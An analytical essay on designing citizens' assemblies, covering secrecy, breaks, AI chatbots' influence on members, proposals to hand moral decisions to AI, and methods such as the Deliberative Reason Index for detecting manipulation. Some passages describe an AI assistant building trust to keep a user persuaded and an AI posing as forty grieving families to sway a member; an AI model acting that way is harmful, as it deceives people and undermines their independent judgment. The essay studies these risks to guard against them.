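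Judges have also traditionally told jurors not to discuss a case among themselves until they have heard all the evidence. Some civil courts have relaxed this rule, and studies of the change have had conflicting results. Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman, in *Speaking rights*, evaluated discussions during civil trials and concluded that talking may help jurors understand the evidence and does not appear to make them prejudge the case. Kerr and Jung, in *Should Jurors Be Allowed to Discuss Trial Evidence Before Deliberation?*, let some simulated juries talk after the plaintiff's case and before the defence's, and found that this early discussion biased their verdicts.

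The experiment is better suited than real trials to detecting a bias, because the researchers controlled who could talk early, while real trials differ from one another in many ways. But people in a simulation have less at stake, so the size of the effect may be different in a courtroom.

An assembly can't forbid its members to talk for months, and would lose most of its value if it did. It can avoid the situation in the experiment by hearing both sides before each break. If the advocates of legalisation speak on Saturday and their opponents three weeks later, members will discuss one side's evidence before they hear the other's.

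### Closed doors and secret votes

The delegates who wrote the American constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 met in secret, while the French constituent assembly of 1789 debated before spectators. Elster, in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), treats the two as opposite extremes.

The American delegates feared that vanity might lead them to defend positions they had taken in public, to avoid looking inconsistent. James Madison later recalled that in private "no man felt himself obliged to retain his opinions" once he stopped believing them. His notes record some exceptionally good arguments, but also hard bargaining, including a warning that the small states might find a foreign ally and a reply that the sword would unite the country if persuasion failed. Elster's explanation for the bargaining is that people behind closed doors have less need to present their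 demands as serving the public good.

In the French assembly, speakers always appealed to the public interest, but some spoke and voted against their convictions. Radical delegates insisted on roll-call votes, which let them circulate the names of their opponents in Paris. According to Elster, the assembly rejected a second chamber and an absolute royal veto largely because of the fear this caused.

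A comparison of two assemblies can't isolate the effect of secrecy, particularly when one of them had angry crowds and royal troops nearby. The mechanisms are still plausible, and Elster recommends a mixture of private committee work and public plenary debate. He suggests Spain's 1978 constitution came closer to the right balance. He also favors holding constitutional assemblies away from capitals and other major cities, to reduce the scope for threats and mass demonstrations.

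Secrecy can hurt people who are excluded from the discussion. Ferejohn, in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, accepts that experts sometimes need closed sessions to design an effective policy, but warns that these can abuse outsiders' interests. For example, disabled people outside an assembly on assisted dying have good reason to want to know which arguments about their lives went unanswered.

Secret voting and secret discussion also solve different problems. A secret ballot stops a lobby from checking whether a member voted as she promised, and stops others at her table from punishing her for her vote. It doesn't prevent one-sided discussion beforehand. Secret voting usually makes it harder for voters to hold their representatives to account, but this matters less for assembly members than for members of parliament because assembly members have no constituents. They can still publish their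 reasons anonymously. The final vote should take place in person, since a relative could watch a member vote online at home.

These considerations suggest different rules for different parts of an assembly:

| Part of the assembly | Who could see it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hearings | Everyone, live | Outsiders can challenge errors and omissions |
| Small-group discussion | Members and staff, with recordings sealed until the end | Members can change their minds without embarrassment |
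| Provisional votes | Nobody sees individual votes, and organisers seal the totals | Lobbies can't learn how close the result is |
| Final vote | Everyone sees the totals and reasons, but no individual votes | The public can judge the result without exposing members |

Sealed recordings could leak, and an evaluator would need access to them while the assembly was still running. Otherwise, a facilitator could steer the discussion at her table for months before anyone checked.

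### Months with a phone in your pocket

Members of an assembly that meets one weekend a month spend most of their time at home. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how a personal AI assistant could gain influence during such periods. The assistant gives good answers about daily life, which its user can check, so she comes to trust it on questions where she can't. Even if the effect of each conversation is temporary, the assistant can keep her persuaded by bringing her back before it wears off. A member who has spent two years asking the same chatbot about recipes and tax forms may well ask it about palliative sedation.

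The essay lists defences for society, including limits on time spent with AI, bans or warning labels for manipulative systems, and filters. For an assembly, the main choices are to ban private chatbots, offer a shared tool or ask members to disclose their chatbot use.

| Rule | What it protects against | How it fails | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on private chatbots | Hidden influence on members who obey | Nobody can enforce it at home | Members lose help with reading, translation and difficult terms |
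| Shared tool | Members receiving different answers that nobody else can inspect | One bias can reach every member, and some will keep using their own chatbot | Money, and staff to check the tool |
| Disclosure | Claims whose origin the group doesn't know | Members forget, or feel embarrassed | Some privacy |

Researchers don't seem to have compared these rules in a real assembly. A total ban looks like the worst choice for a long assembly, because only conscientious members would follow it. It is more practical for short periods, such as the final weekend, when members could leave their phones at the door. Between sessions, a shared tool with a published log gives members a reason to ask their questions where others can check the answers.

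Disclosure works best if members give the source of any outside claim they raise, but need not report every conversation with a chatbot. Staff could add each claim to a common list for advisers from both camps to answer. The advisers would then publicly correct a false figure about Belgium, even if the member had forgotten which chatbot supplied it.

Targeted messages are a separate problem, since members don't choose to receive them. Personalisation added little to persuasion in the British experiments, so the greater danger may be false identities and the number of messages. An AI system could pose as forty grieving families, write to a member with a different story and style for each, and answer her replies. She might reasonably take the letters as evidence that such cases are common.

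A campaign to influence the members needs to know who they are. Organisers could withhold names and photographs until after the final vote, and give members an address for forwarding any messages from people trying to influence them. Logging these messages would show whether many members had received similar ones, which no member could see alone. Anonymity would be imperfect, because members tell their friends and some want to speak to the press. Anonymity would also make conflicts of interest harder for journalists to uncover, so an independent official should check for those privately.

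In an online meeting, a participant may not be the person chosen by lottery, or may not be a person at all. Organisers can check identity documents and meet each member once in person before any online session. These checks are hard to do in an open consultation, where anyone may comment, so organisers shouldn't treat the number of comments as a measure of public support. Identity checks also can't show whether a member has pasted in a chatbot's opinion as her own, which matters most in systems like the Habermas Machine, where members only type. Asking members to explain their views aloud gives them a reason to think those views through, even if a chatbot helped with the first draft.

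### Breaks, second votes and delays

A break before the final vote would probably let some of a chatbot's influence fade, but it would also give lobbies more time to reach members. Turning off the shared chatbot and keeping totals private during the break would limit that opportunity. Members will also forget some good evidence, so they should get a short, balanced review when they return.

A second vote would let members correct a decision they made while tired or moved by a powerful speech. Suppose 55 of 100 members favour legalisation in June and 47 in July. The organisers would learn that the majority was fragile, though not which vote was better, and they could schedule more discussion or report both results. Keeping the June vote provisional and secret matters because, as Madison argued, members who had announced their choice might stick to it out of pride.

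Elster also recommends that, where possible, a new constitution take effect some time after its adoption. Drafters who don't know exactly who will hold power by then have less reason to write rules for short-term advantage. France's law on assisted dying came more than three years after its convention ended. A long gap gives doctors, patients and parliament time to find mistakes, but it also gives a government time to shelve proposals it dislikes. A fixed date for the government's public response would reduce that risk.

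More time isn't always better. Elster favours a deadline so that no group can get its way by delaying, and he notes that people with all the time they need may never agree. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines a global convention in *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*. The delegates would have one month to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI. To combine this deadline with flexibility, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it, so that each short period of reflection could lead to a longer one if they needed it.

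The same essay acknowledges that bad arrangements can also grow this way. Rulers who secure ten years in power might use that time to secure another twenty. The people who gain from extending a process therefore shouldn't be the only ones with the right to extend it. In an assembly, members could vote by secret ballot on whether to add a weekend, with its budget agreed in advance.

### The long reflection

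Some philosophers want humanity as a whole to take time for a "long reflection", in which people would secure themselves against catastrophe and then work out what is worth doing, before taking irreversible steps such as settling the galaxy. In 2018 the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that ten billion people might debate for 10,000 years.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could prevent major change for that long. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes him arguing that many small choices add up, within decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war. Whoever ran that system could capture the reflection as thoroughly as a government can capture an assembly.

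Dai objects to the emphasis on reflection. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argues that humans are too flawed to begin building or overseeing powerful AI, however much time they have to think. He says they are bad at philosophy, overconfident about it and easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. He proposes a long process of correcting those flaws, and is hopeful because humanity has somehow made moral progress before. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* helped popularise the long reflection, replied that he sees reflection and correction as parts of the same thing. Dai and Ord may still disagree about the order of events. Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until the correction is largely finished, because people might end it early out of shared overconfidence.

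*For A Deep Reflection* argues that something like a long reflection need not take long once AI can automate intellectual work. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, has the impression that people in the field now take seriously the idea that it could take weeks or months. He thinks this conflates two activities, which he calls learning and becoming.

Learning means reaching more accurate beliefs, and AI can speed it up greatly. People could defer to an AI's findings at once, although understanding them would take longer. Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. Torges argues that at least part of this is a choice rather than a discovery, so an AI can't finish it for someone.

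Suppose an AI simulates a vengeful man's future and tells him that, after enough reflection, he would give up his wish for revenge. The report may give him a reason to reflect, but he still wants revenge and hasn't had the experiences that would change him. Different simulations might also reach different results, and he would have to choose which to trust. Predicting his choice doesn't help him either. He would learn only what he was going to do anyway, unless hearing the prediction determined his choice, in which case he wouldn't have decided for himself.

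Torges thinks AI can take part in becoming only as a mentor, friend or artist might, by encouraging and warning people. People would then have to learn to tell which influences serve them and which undermine them. This raises Christiano's problem again, because a good mentor and a skilled manipulator may say many of the same things.

Torges's distinction is persuasive, but his claim that becoming happens on the timescale of a human life is less certain. Some people change their values after a single bereavement or friendship. Evidence from mini-publics doesn't settle the question. The changes in policy opinion at America in One Room mostly faded, perhaps because participants had learned new facts without changing their deeper values, or perhaps because they forgot what they had learned.

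### Handing moral decisions to AI

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion, proposing that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. These systems should also keep examining their values, since even one that seemed wise would repeat today's moral mistakes if it kept today's values. Almost every past society accepted serious wrongs as normal, and ours probably does too.

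On this view, giving human decision-makers better advice wouldn't be enough, because people often ignore moral arguments that are too demanding. If an AI explained that wild animals suffer on a vast scale, most people would carry on as before. Bentham's Bulldog expects most future minds to be digital and fears that humans would neglect them too.

Under the proposal, people should first have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, are excellent at philosophy, and have preferences that are stable but open to good reasons. The systems should also prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then spend a period advising on major decisions. If moral truths exist, the systems should pursue them. If not, the systems should seek a compromise among the views people would reach after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would end up with one theory, that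 theory would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament.

Bentham's Bulldog compares this to electing representatives and to leaving the future to our grandchildren. Voters can remove a representative, but it is unclear how people could take power back from AI systems that controlled the law and the economy. Requiring an AI to stay open to changing its mind doesn't give people a way to overrule it.

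Testing for moral wisdom is also harder than testing for competence. The essay suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing philosophy benchmarks. But philosophers disagree about many of the most important questions, and an AI could impress them by arguing well for a mistaken view. They would probably spot such mistakes more often than participants in the persuasion experiments spotted false claims, but nobody has shown that they would spot enough of them.

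Torges's argument creates a further difficulty for the compromise. The AI would have to predict what people would value after reflection, and if reflection is partly a choice, there may be no settled answer to predict. Someone would also have to choose the method of reflection, which would determine how many seats each view received. Bentham's Bulldog can reply that humans face the same uncertainty and usually handle it worse. That reply has some force for urgent decisions, where waiting also harms people.

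Handing decisions to an AI becomes much more attractive if there are moral truths and people can verify that the AI is good at finding them. But if people partly create their values by living and choosing, an AI that decides for them leaves out part of the purpose of reflection. Dai's pessimism about people's philosophical ability weakens the case for human control and the case for handing over, because people who are bad at philosophy may govern badly and may also choose the wrong AI to replace them.

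An assembly could try a cautious version of the advisory period. An AI would study the evidence on assisted dying and write a recommendation. The organisers would keep it sealed until the members had cast a provisional vote. Members could then read the AI's reasons, argue with them and vote again. Repeating this across many assemblies would show how often the AI disagreed with citizens and how often its reasons changed their minds. It would not show who was right, because there is no known correct answer to whether a doctor should help a dying patient who is too weak to take the drug unaided.

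## Testing whether a change of view was reflection or manipulation

Organisers can investigate why an assembly's members changed their views between two votes, even when nobody can say which vote was right. Asking them is easiest, but people can feel satisfied and included while being steered, as the DeepMind charity experiments suggested.

Organisers therefore need to measure perception, process and outcome separately. Perception is what members report afterwards, such as how much they trusted the facilitator. Process is what happened in the room, including who spoke, what reasons they gave and which claims members heard. Outcome is how opinions changed and how well people's choices fit their reasons.

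These measures can give different results. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had Americans discuss policy with one of six LLMs and then rate the conversation. People found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most of these qualities. Yet all six models shifted people's views in much the same way, so an organiser who chose a chatbot by its ratings would have learned little about its influence.

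High scores for the quality of a discussion can also mislead. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports 1,320 simulated discussions in which five AI agents debated topics from real citizens' assemblies. Software scored the discussions for respect, justification and engagement with others. The agents averaged 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for people at a Europe-wide Deliberative Poll. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate well, the fit between the agents' reasons and their choices improved only about 30% as much as it does in human assemblies. AI agents may differ from citizens here, but the result shows that polite, well-argued discussion can leave a group's reasoning almost unchanged. Flechtner raises a similar doubt about participants' high rankings of the Habermas Machine's statements.

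### Whether people know how far they moved

Members may not know that their opinions have changed. Finnish researchers checked this in two mini-publics, one on nuclear power in 2006 with 135 members and one on immigration in 2012 with 207. Members answered the same policy questions before and after deliberating. At the end, about one in five said they thought their position had changed.

These answers only weakly matched the surveys. People who had switched sides on more questions were slightly more likely to report a change, with correlations of 0.19 for nuclear power and 0.24 for immigration. People who had moved further towards the side they already favoured were less likely to report one (−0.32 and −0.20). The nuclear power figures are shaky, because the link with switching sides disappeared with another type of correlation. Members were no better at noticing changes if they had written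 a joint statement or sat in a mixed group.

The researchers conclude that people can become more extreme without realising it, but their method of counting may explain part of the pattern. Someone who switches sides on a question cannot also move further towards her original side, so people who correctly reported a switch would tend to score low on the other measure. A member who moves from 7 to 9 in favour of a policy may also reasonably feel that she holds the same position more firmly.

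Despite these doubts, a survey at the start is better than relying on members' recollections. Organisers could also ask members to write down the main reasons for their views before the first session, so that they have a record to compare with their views at the end.

### Using Deliberative Polls as a benchmark

Surveying people before and after shows which way their views moved, but organisers need a benchmark for that change. Hewitt and colleagues propose using the Deliberative Poll, whose balanced design is meant to change minds fairly. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as such a poll, that is some reason to think its influence is legitimate. People can accept this standard without first agreeing on which policy is right.

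The team used four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total: America in One Room, its successors on climate and democratic reform, and the American part of Meta's forum on generative AI. It picked 65 proposals on 12 topics, including a wealth tax, identity checks for voters and whether chatbots may give offensive answers. It left out immigration and other subjects where the relevant facts had changed too much since the polls.

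The experiment had 4,088 American participants. Each rated policy proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1, and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss their topic and the rest to talk about travel. The policy discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and the models' only special instruction in them was to keep their names and makers secret. The experiment therefore tested how ordinary chatbots influence people without being told to persuade.

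Hewitt and colleagues compared each proposal's average shift in the original poll with its average shift after the chatbot conversations. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the conversations, both for questions about American policy (p = 0.02) and for questions about AI (p = 0.01). Among people who had talked about travel, they found no significant association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

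This is reasonable evidence that ordinary chatbots and Deliberative Polls tend to push average opinion the same way. The travel group provides weaker evidence than it seems to. It had only about 85 people per topic, so its averages were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect. Establishing that the groups differ would also require a direct test of the difference, not just a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other.

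### Why the same average can hide a different process

The chatbots did not bring political opponents closer. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the 0-to-10 scale. After the chatbot conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, which could easily be chance. The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations, but not significantly more than in the travel group.

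Matching averages can hide such a difference. Suppose a group has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and Republicans rate a proposal at 3 while Democrats rate it at 7, for an average of 5. In a poll, Republicans move to 5 and Democrats stay at 7. After talking to a chatbot, Republicans move to 4 and Democrats to 8. The average rises to 6 both times, but the gap between the parties halves in the poll and stays the same with the chatbot.

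Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this explanation. Chatbot users also never had to face an opponent. The polls lasted much longer and involved different people in different years, so we can't tell from the comparison which feature missing from the chatbot conversations mattered.

Even if the parties had moved in the same way, their reasons might have differed. Poll participants might support more hospice funding because they learn how few beds there are, while chatbot users reach the same view after reading invented stories. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or only one side of the story. The views might also match because the experts who write briefings and the texts that train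 LLMs omit the same arguments.

Kroner Dale and colleagues do not want developers to train models to match the polls. Another random sample of citizens might have changed its mind differently, and even careful organisers have to choose what goes into a briefing. A chatbot with better information might also be right to move people the opposite way. The team therefore treats a zero or negative association as a warning but does not aim for a perfect match. A model rewarded for matching would also learn to lead users to answers its developers already knew.

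The team hopes to test each new model on simulated users and run a human experiment only when the simulation gives an unusual result. But Flechtner found that AI groups began with about a third of the variety of opinion found in human assemblies, and that their opinions spread out slightly where people's had converged. In a small pilot, giving the agents distinct personas based on real survey answers made them more varied than people, but their reasoning still did not change the way people's does. A simulation might therefore miss the difference in polarisation that the human experiment revealed.

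The benchmark also needs a recent poll on the same proposals. For an assembly considering new safeguards for assisted dying, there may be none.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

Another approach looks for consistency within the group itself. The Deliberative Reason Index measures how far people who agree on the considerations also agree on the options. Before and after deliberation, members privately rate or sort around 20 to 40 statements about the issue and rank a smaller set of policies, usually fewer than ten. Researchers then compare every possible pair of members:

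DRI = 1 − (2/n) × Σ |ρ_C − ρ_P|

n is the number of pairs. For each pair, ρ_C is the correlation between the two members' answers on the considerations, and ρ_P is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. The formula adds up (Σ) the absolute differences between the two correlations for all pairs.

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only members, and to keep the arithmetic short they rank five considerations and four policies.

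| | Ana's rank | Ben's rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Considerations** | | | |
| Some patients have pain that nobody can relieve | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody should feel pressure to die | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Patients should choose how they die | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Doctors should not take part in killing | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The law should save the health service money | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Policies** | | | |
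| Legalise assisted dying for the terminally ill | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Try it in a few hospitals | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Keep the ban | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Legalise it for any adult | 4 | 4 | 0 |

For m ranked items, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences)/(m(m² − 1)). This gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8 for the considerations and 1 − 48/60 = 0.2 for the policies. The two correlations differ by 0.6, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. Ana and Ben see the issue in much the same way but want different laws, and neither can name a difference in values that would explain the disagreement.

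Deliberation could raise their score in several ways:

| What happens | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on policies | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| They find a policy order that fits their shared concerns | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| They discover that their values differ more than they thought | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Both adopt the chatbot's whole account of the issue | 1 | 1 | 1 |

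Agreement alone therefore doesn't raise the index, which makes the index a useful check on systems that produce agreeable statements. But it can't distinguish the last row from the two above it.

Flechtner gives the range as −1 to 1, but the formula can produce lower scores. Two people who ranked the considerations identically and the policies in opposite orders would score −3. Real groups are rarely so inconsistent. The Queensland jury on the Bloomfield Track had one of the lower starting scores, −0.07, which rose to 0.49. In an experiment in Uppsala, Sweden, Niemeyer and colleagues found that scores improved in two deliberating groups but not in a control group that only answered the surveys, so answering the same questions twice probably doesn't explain the gains.

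### Group-building, votes and stakeholders

Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, analysed all 22 mini-publics (427 participants) for which researchers had measured the index. The index rose significantly in 14 and fell significantly in one. The other seven changes were too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero.

To find out why the results varied, the researchers used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features shared by cases with the same outcome. Two combinations were associated with large gains. In one, ordinary citizens considered a fairly simple question and had considerable influence over the decision, as when residents of Fremantle, Australia, discussed a bridge. In the other, citizens had less influence but more time, did not vote, and began with group-building, which is preparatory work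 such as agreeing on their own rules for discussion. Group-building may make members more willing to listen to people they disagree with.

Scores stayed flat or fell when people with a direct stake in the issue had considerable influence over the decision, and in short processes with a vote and no group-building. In Valsamoggia, Italy, an improvised vote seems to have turned a discussion into a contest between fixed positions.

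The finding about stakeholders is consistent with the worry that interested parties argue strategically, but it rests on only two of the 22 groups, with 28 measured members between them. One was drawn from support groups for people with genetic conditions, whose members had good reason to care about the outcome. This is too little evidence to justify excluding patients from a discussion of assisted dying.

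The finding about votes has a larger gap, because none of the 22 mini-publics combined serious group-building with a vote. The analysis therefore can't separate the harm of voting from the harm of skipping the preparation. Many organisers would want members to prepare well, talk for months and then vote. Until somebody measures that combination, the evidence supports delaying the vote more than abolishing it.

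### What the index misses

The index detects a mismatch between people's reasons and their choices, so it could expose a facilitator who pushes them towards a policy without changing how they see the issue. It is much less likely to expose someone who changes both how they see the issue and what they choose. Niemeyer and colleagues concede that members who unconsciously adopted an expert's framework could raise the score. They think this is unlikely when members hear from advocates on several sides, and their own checks found no sign of it. This is less reassuring if all the members rely on one chatbot between sessions, because they would all get the same account of the issue.

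The index also can't detect considerations missing from the survey. If no statement mentions disabled patients, members can score perfectly without thinking about them, so opposing advisers should approve the list of statements as well as the briefing book. The index can't detect false beliefs either, since a group that wrongly believes most patients die in agony can still draw consistent conclusions from that belief.

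In *Fostering Reasoning in the Politically Disengaged*, a study of three Swiss climate panels, Veri (2024) warns that one unusual member of a small group can have a disproportionate effect on the score, because she appears in a pair with everyone else. Using methods that limit this effect, Veri found that people who seldom voted in elections benefited most. Their average score rose from 0.03 to 0.37, while regular voters' average rose from 0.22 to 0.32. An organiser who published only the group's total would have missed this difference, which matters for protection because a process could help confident members and leave others behind.

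### Asking members to endorse the change

The endorsement test, unlike these measures, depends on what the person herself thinks of the influence. A change of view passes if she would accept it knowing how it came about. Unlike Tarsney's test of what someone would choose under semi-ideal conditions, it concerns how she reached the view, so a member could fail it even if she would have held the same view anyway.

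To apply the test, organisers would first show a member her original answers, since she may not remember them. They would then show her what the chatbot told her, its instructions and the relevant evidence it left out. A member who had read six true stories about patients under pressure might learn that the chatbot had left out sixty other accounts. She might say that the stories taught her something important and that she stands by her view, or she might feel that the chatbot had manipulated her.

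Under this test, she is the judge of her own values, and a large change may be a good one. The test also catches hidden influence that a fact-checker would miss. But it becomes circular when the influence has changed the standard she uses to judge that influence. Suppose the chatbot has spent months persuading her that strong feelings are the best guide to moral truth. When she learns that it chose the stories for their emotional force, she may approve, because she now thinks people ought to decide that way.

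The philosopher John Christman tried to avoid this problem in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). On his account, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted its development had she been paying attention to it, as long as nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. The condition about reflection easily rules out hypnosis. But to apply it to the chatbot, we have to decide whether teaching someone to trust strong feelings impairs her reflection or teaches her a respectable view about ethics, which is close to the question we started with.

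Organisers could ask members at the outset which kinds of influence they would accept. One member might accept being moved by a patient's story as long as she also hears one from the other side. At the end, she would judge the process by both her original standard and her current one. Using the original standard protects her from a chatbot that changes her standard along the way, but it also gives too much weight to her earlier views. A man who arrived believing that he should always defer to his doctor may have learned, for good reasons, to think for himself. A conflict between the two standards is therefore a reason to look more closely at what happened, but it can't prove manipulation.

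People who did not take part could also judge the record. The chatbot has not shifted their standards, though campaigns and upbringing may have. If members approve of the process but most outsiders from both camps object to it, organisers have a strong reason to investigate.

### Changing the AI and comparing results

Experiments can avoid some of this circularity because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the influence. Organisers change one feature of the AI, randomly assign people to the versions and compare their final views.

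| Test | What a difference suggests | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the side the AI favours | The outcome depends on who writes its instructions | Influence that is the same in both versions |
| Swap the model | One supplier's model has its own slant or persuasive strength | A slant that the models share |
| Remove the AI | The AI changes the result | Bias in the briefing, the remit or the human facilitation |

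Suppose final support for assisted dying averages 58 points when a chatbot argues for it, 46 when the chatbot argues against it and 49 with no chatbot. The 12-point gap between the two versions shows how much the person writing the chatbot's instructions can influence people's views. It doesn't show that either version was manipulative, because each may have given sound arguments that the other left out. The chatbot also moved people further in favour (9 points) than against (3 points). Perhaps the case for legalisation is stronger, or the model argues it better.

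A reversal test suits an AI that openly takes a side. For a supposedly neutral assistant, organisers could reverse smaller features, such as which side's arguments come first. If people's final opinions depend on which side came first, the assistant is steering them even though its answers contain both sides. If they don't, that is a good sign, but it could also mean that people had already made up their minds or ignored the assistant.

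Swapping one model for another is a similarly ambiguous test. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences between their six models' effects on people's views. The effects differed on one topic, American emissions targets, but that difference was no longer reliable after they adjusted for having tested twelve topics. They find this reassuring, and it does suggest that no single company was pushing users in an unusual direction. But the results would look the same if all six models had learned a common slant.

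The comparison without AI addresses that possibility only if the control group uses no AI at all. In *DeliberationBench*, the control group talked about travel with a chatbot. That was a sensible way to measure the effect of discussing a particular topic, but half of the 12 topics concerned chatbots themselves, and a pleasant chat about travel could affect what someone thinks of chatbots. In an assembly, the group without AI would also have to avoid private chatbots at home. Its human facilitator might also be biased, so the comparison would show what the AI adds to the process but not whether the rest of the process was fair.

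All these tests need more people than an assembly has. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, organisers need about 250 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. If people talk in groups of ten and a tenth of the variation depends on which group they are in, organisers need about 480 per condition. They could instead run the tests on volunteers beforehand, as with AI facilitators, which would also avoid exposing half the members to a deliberately slanted chatbot.

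### What EU law prohibits

Some influence is illegal whatever the tests find. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits manipulative AI when all of the following conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
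- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. It too applies only when the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidance on these bans does not bind the courts, but it shows how the Commission understands the law. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, respects people's ability to choose, and may appeal to emotion as well as reason. It also interprets "purposefully" broadly, so a system that has learned manipulative techniques in training can meet this condition even if its provider never intended it to. The Commission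 mainly considers physical, psychological, and financial or economic harm, which wider harm to society may aggravate.

If a supplier gave an assembly in the EU a secretly persuasive "coach" like the one in the Hong Kong experiment, the technique would probably count as manipulative or deceptive, and a changed vote could count as a distorted decision. The six true stories are a harder case, because a tool could lawfully use them if it openly argued one side but would come closer to breaching the ban if it claimed to be neutral. A facilitator that merely repeats an unusual proposal too often probably falls outside the ban, since the repetition is hardly a purposeful technique.

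Harm is the greater obstacle, because a member who votes differently after a slanted answer has not obviously suffered significant harm. Patients might be harmed if a bad law followed, but parliament would first have to debate and pass it, and a supplier could argue that the assembly only gave advice. The case would be stronger if a chatbot had exploited a disabled member's fear of being a burden and caused her serious distress. Most subtle steering of an assembly therefore seems to fall outside Article 5, although a regulator might interpret harm more broadly.

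The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them. An assembly's internal vote is neither an election nor a referendum, so this provision probably doesn't cover it. The Act also doesn't cover human facilitators who steer a group without AI. Organisers can set a stricter rule in their contracts by forbidding a system from favouring a side without members' knowledge. They could enforce the rule by inspecting the system's instructions and testing its answers, without having to prove harm.
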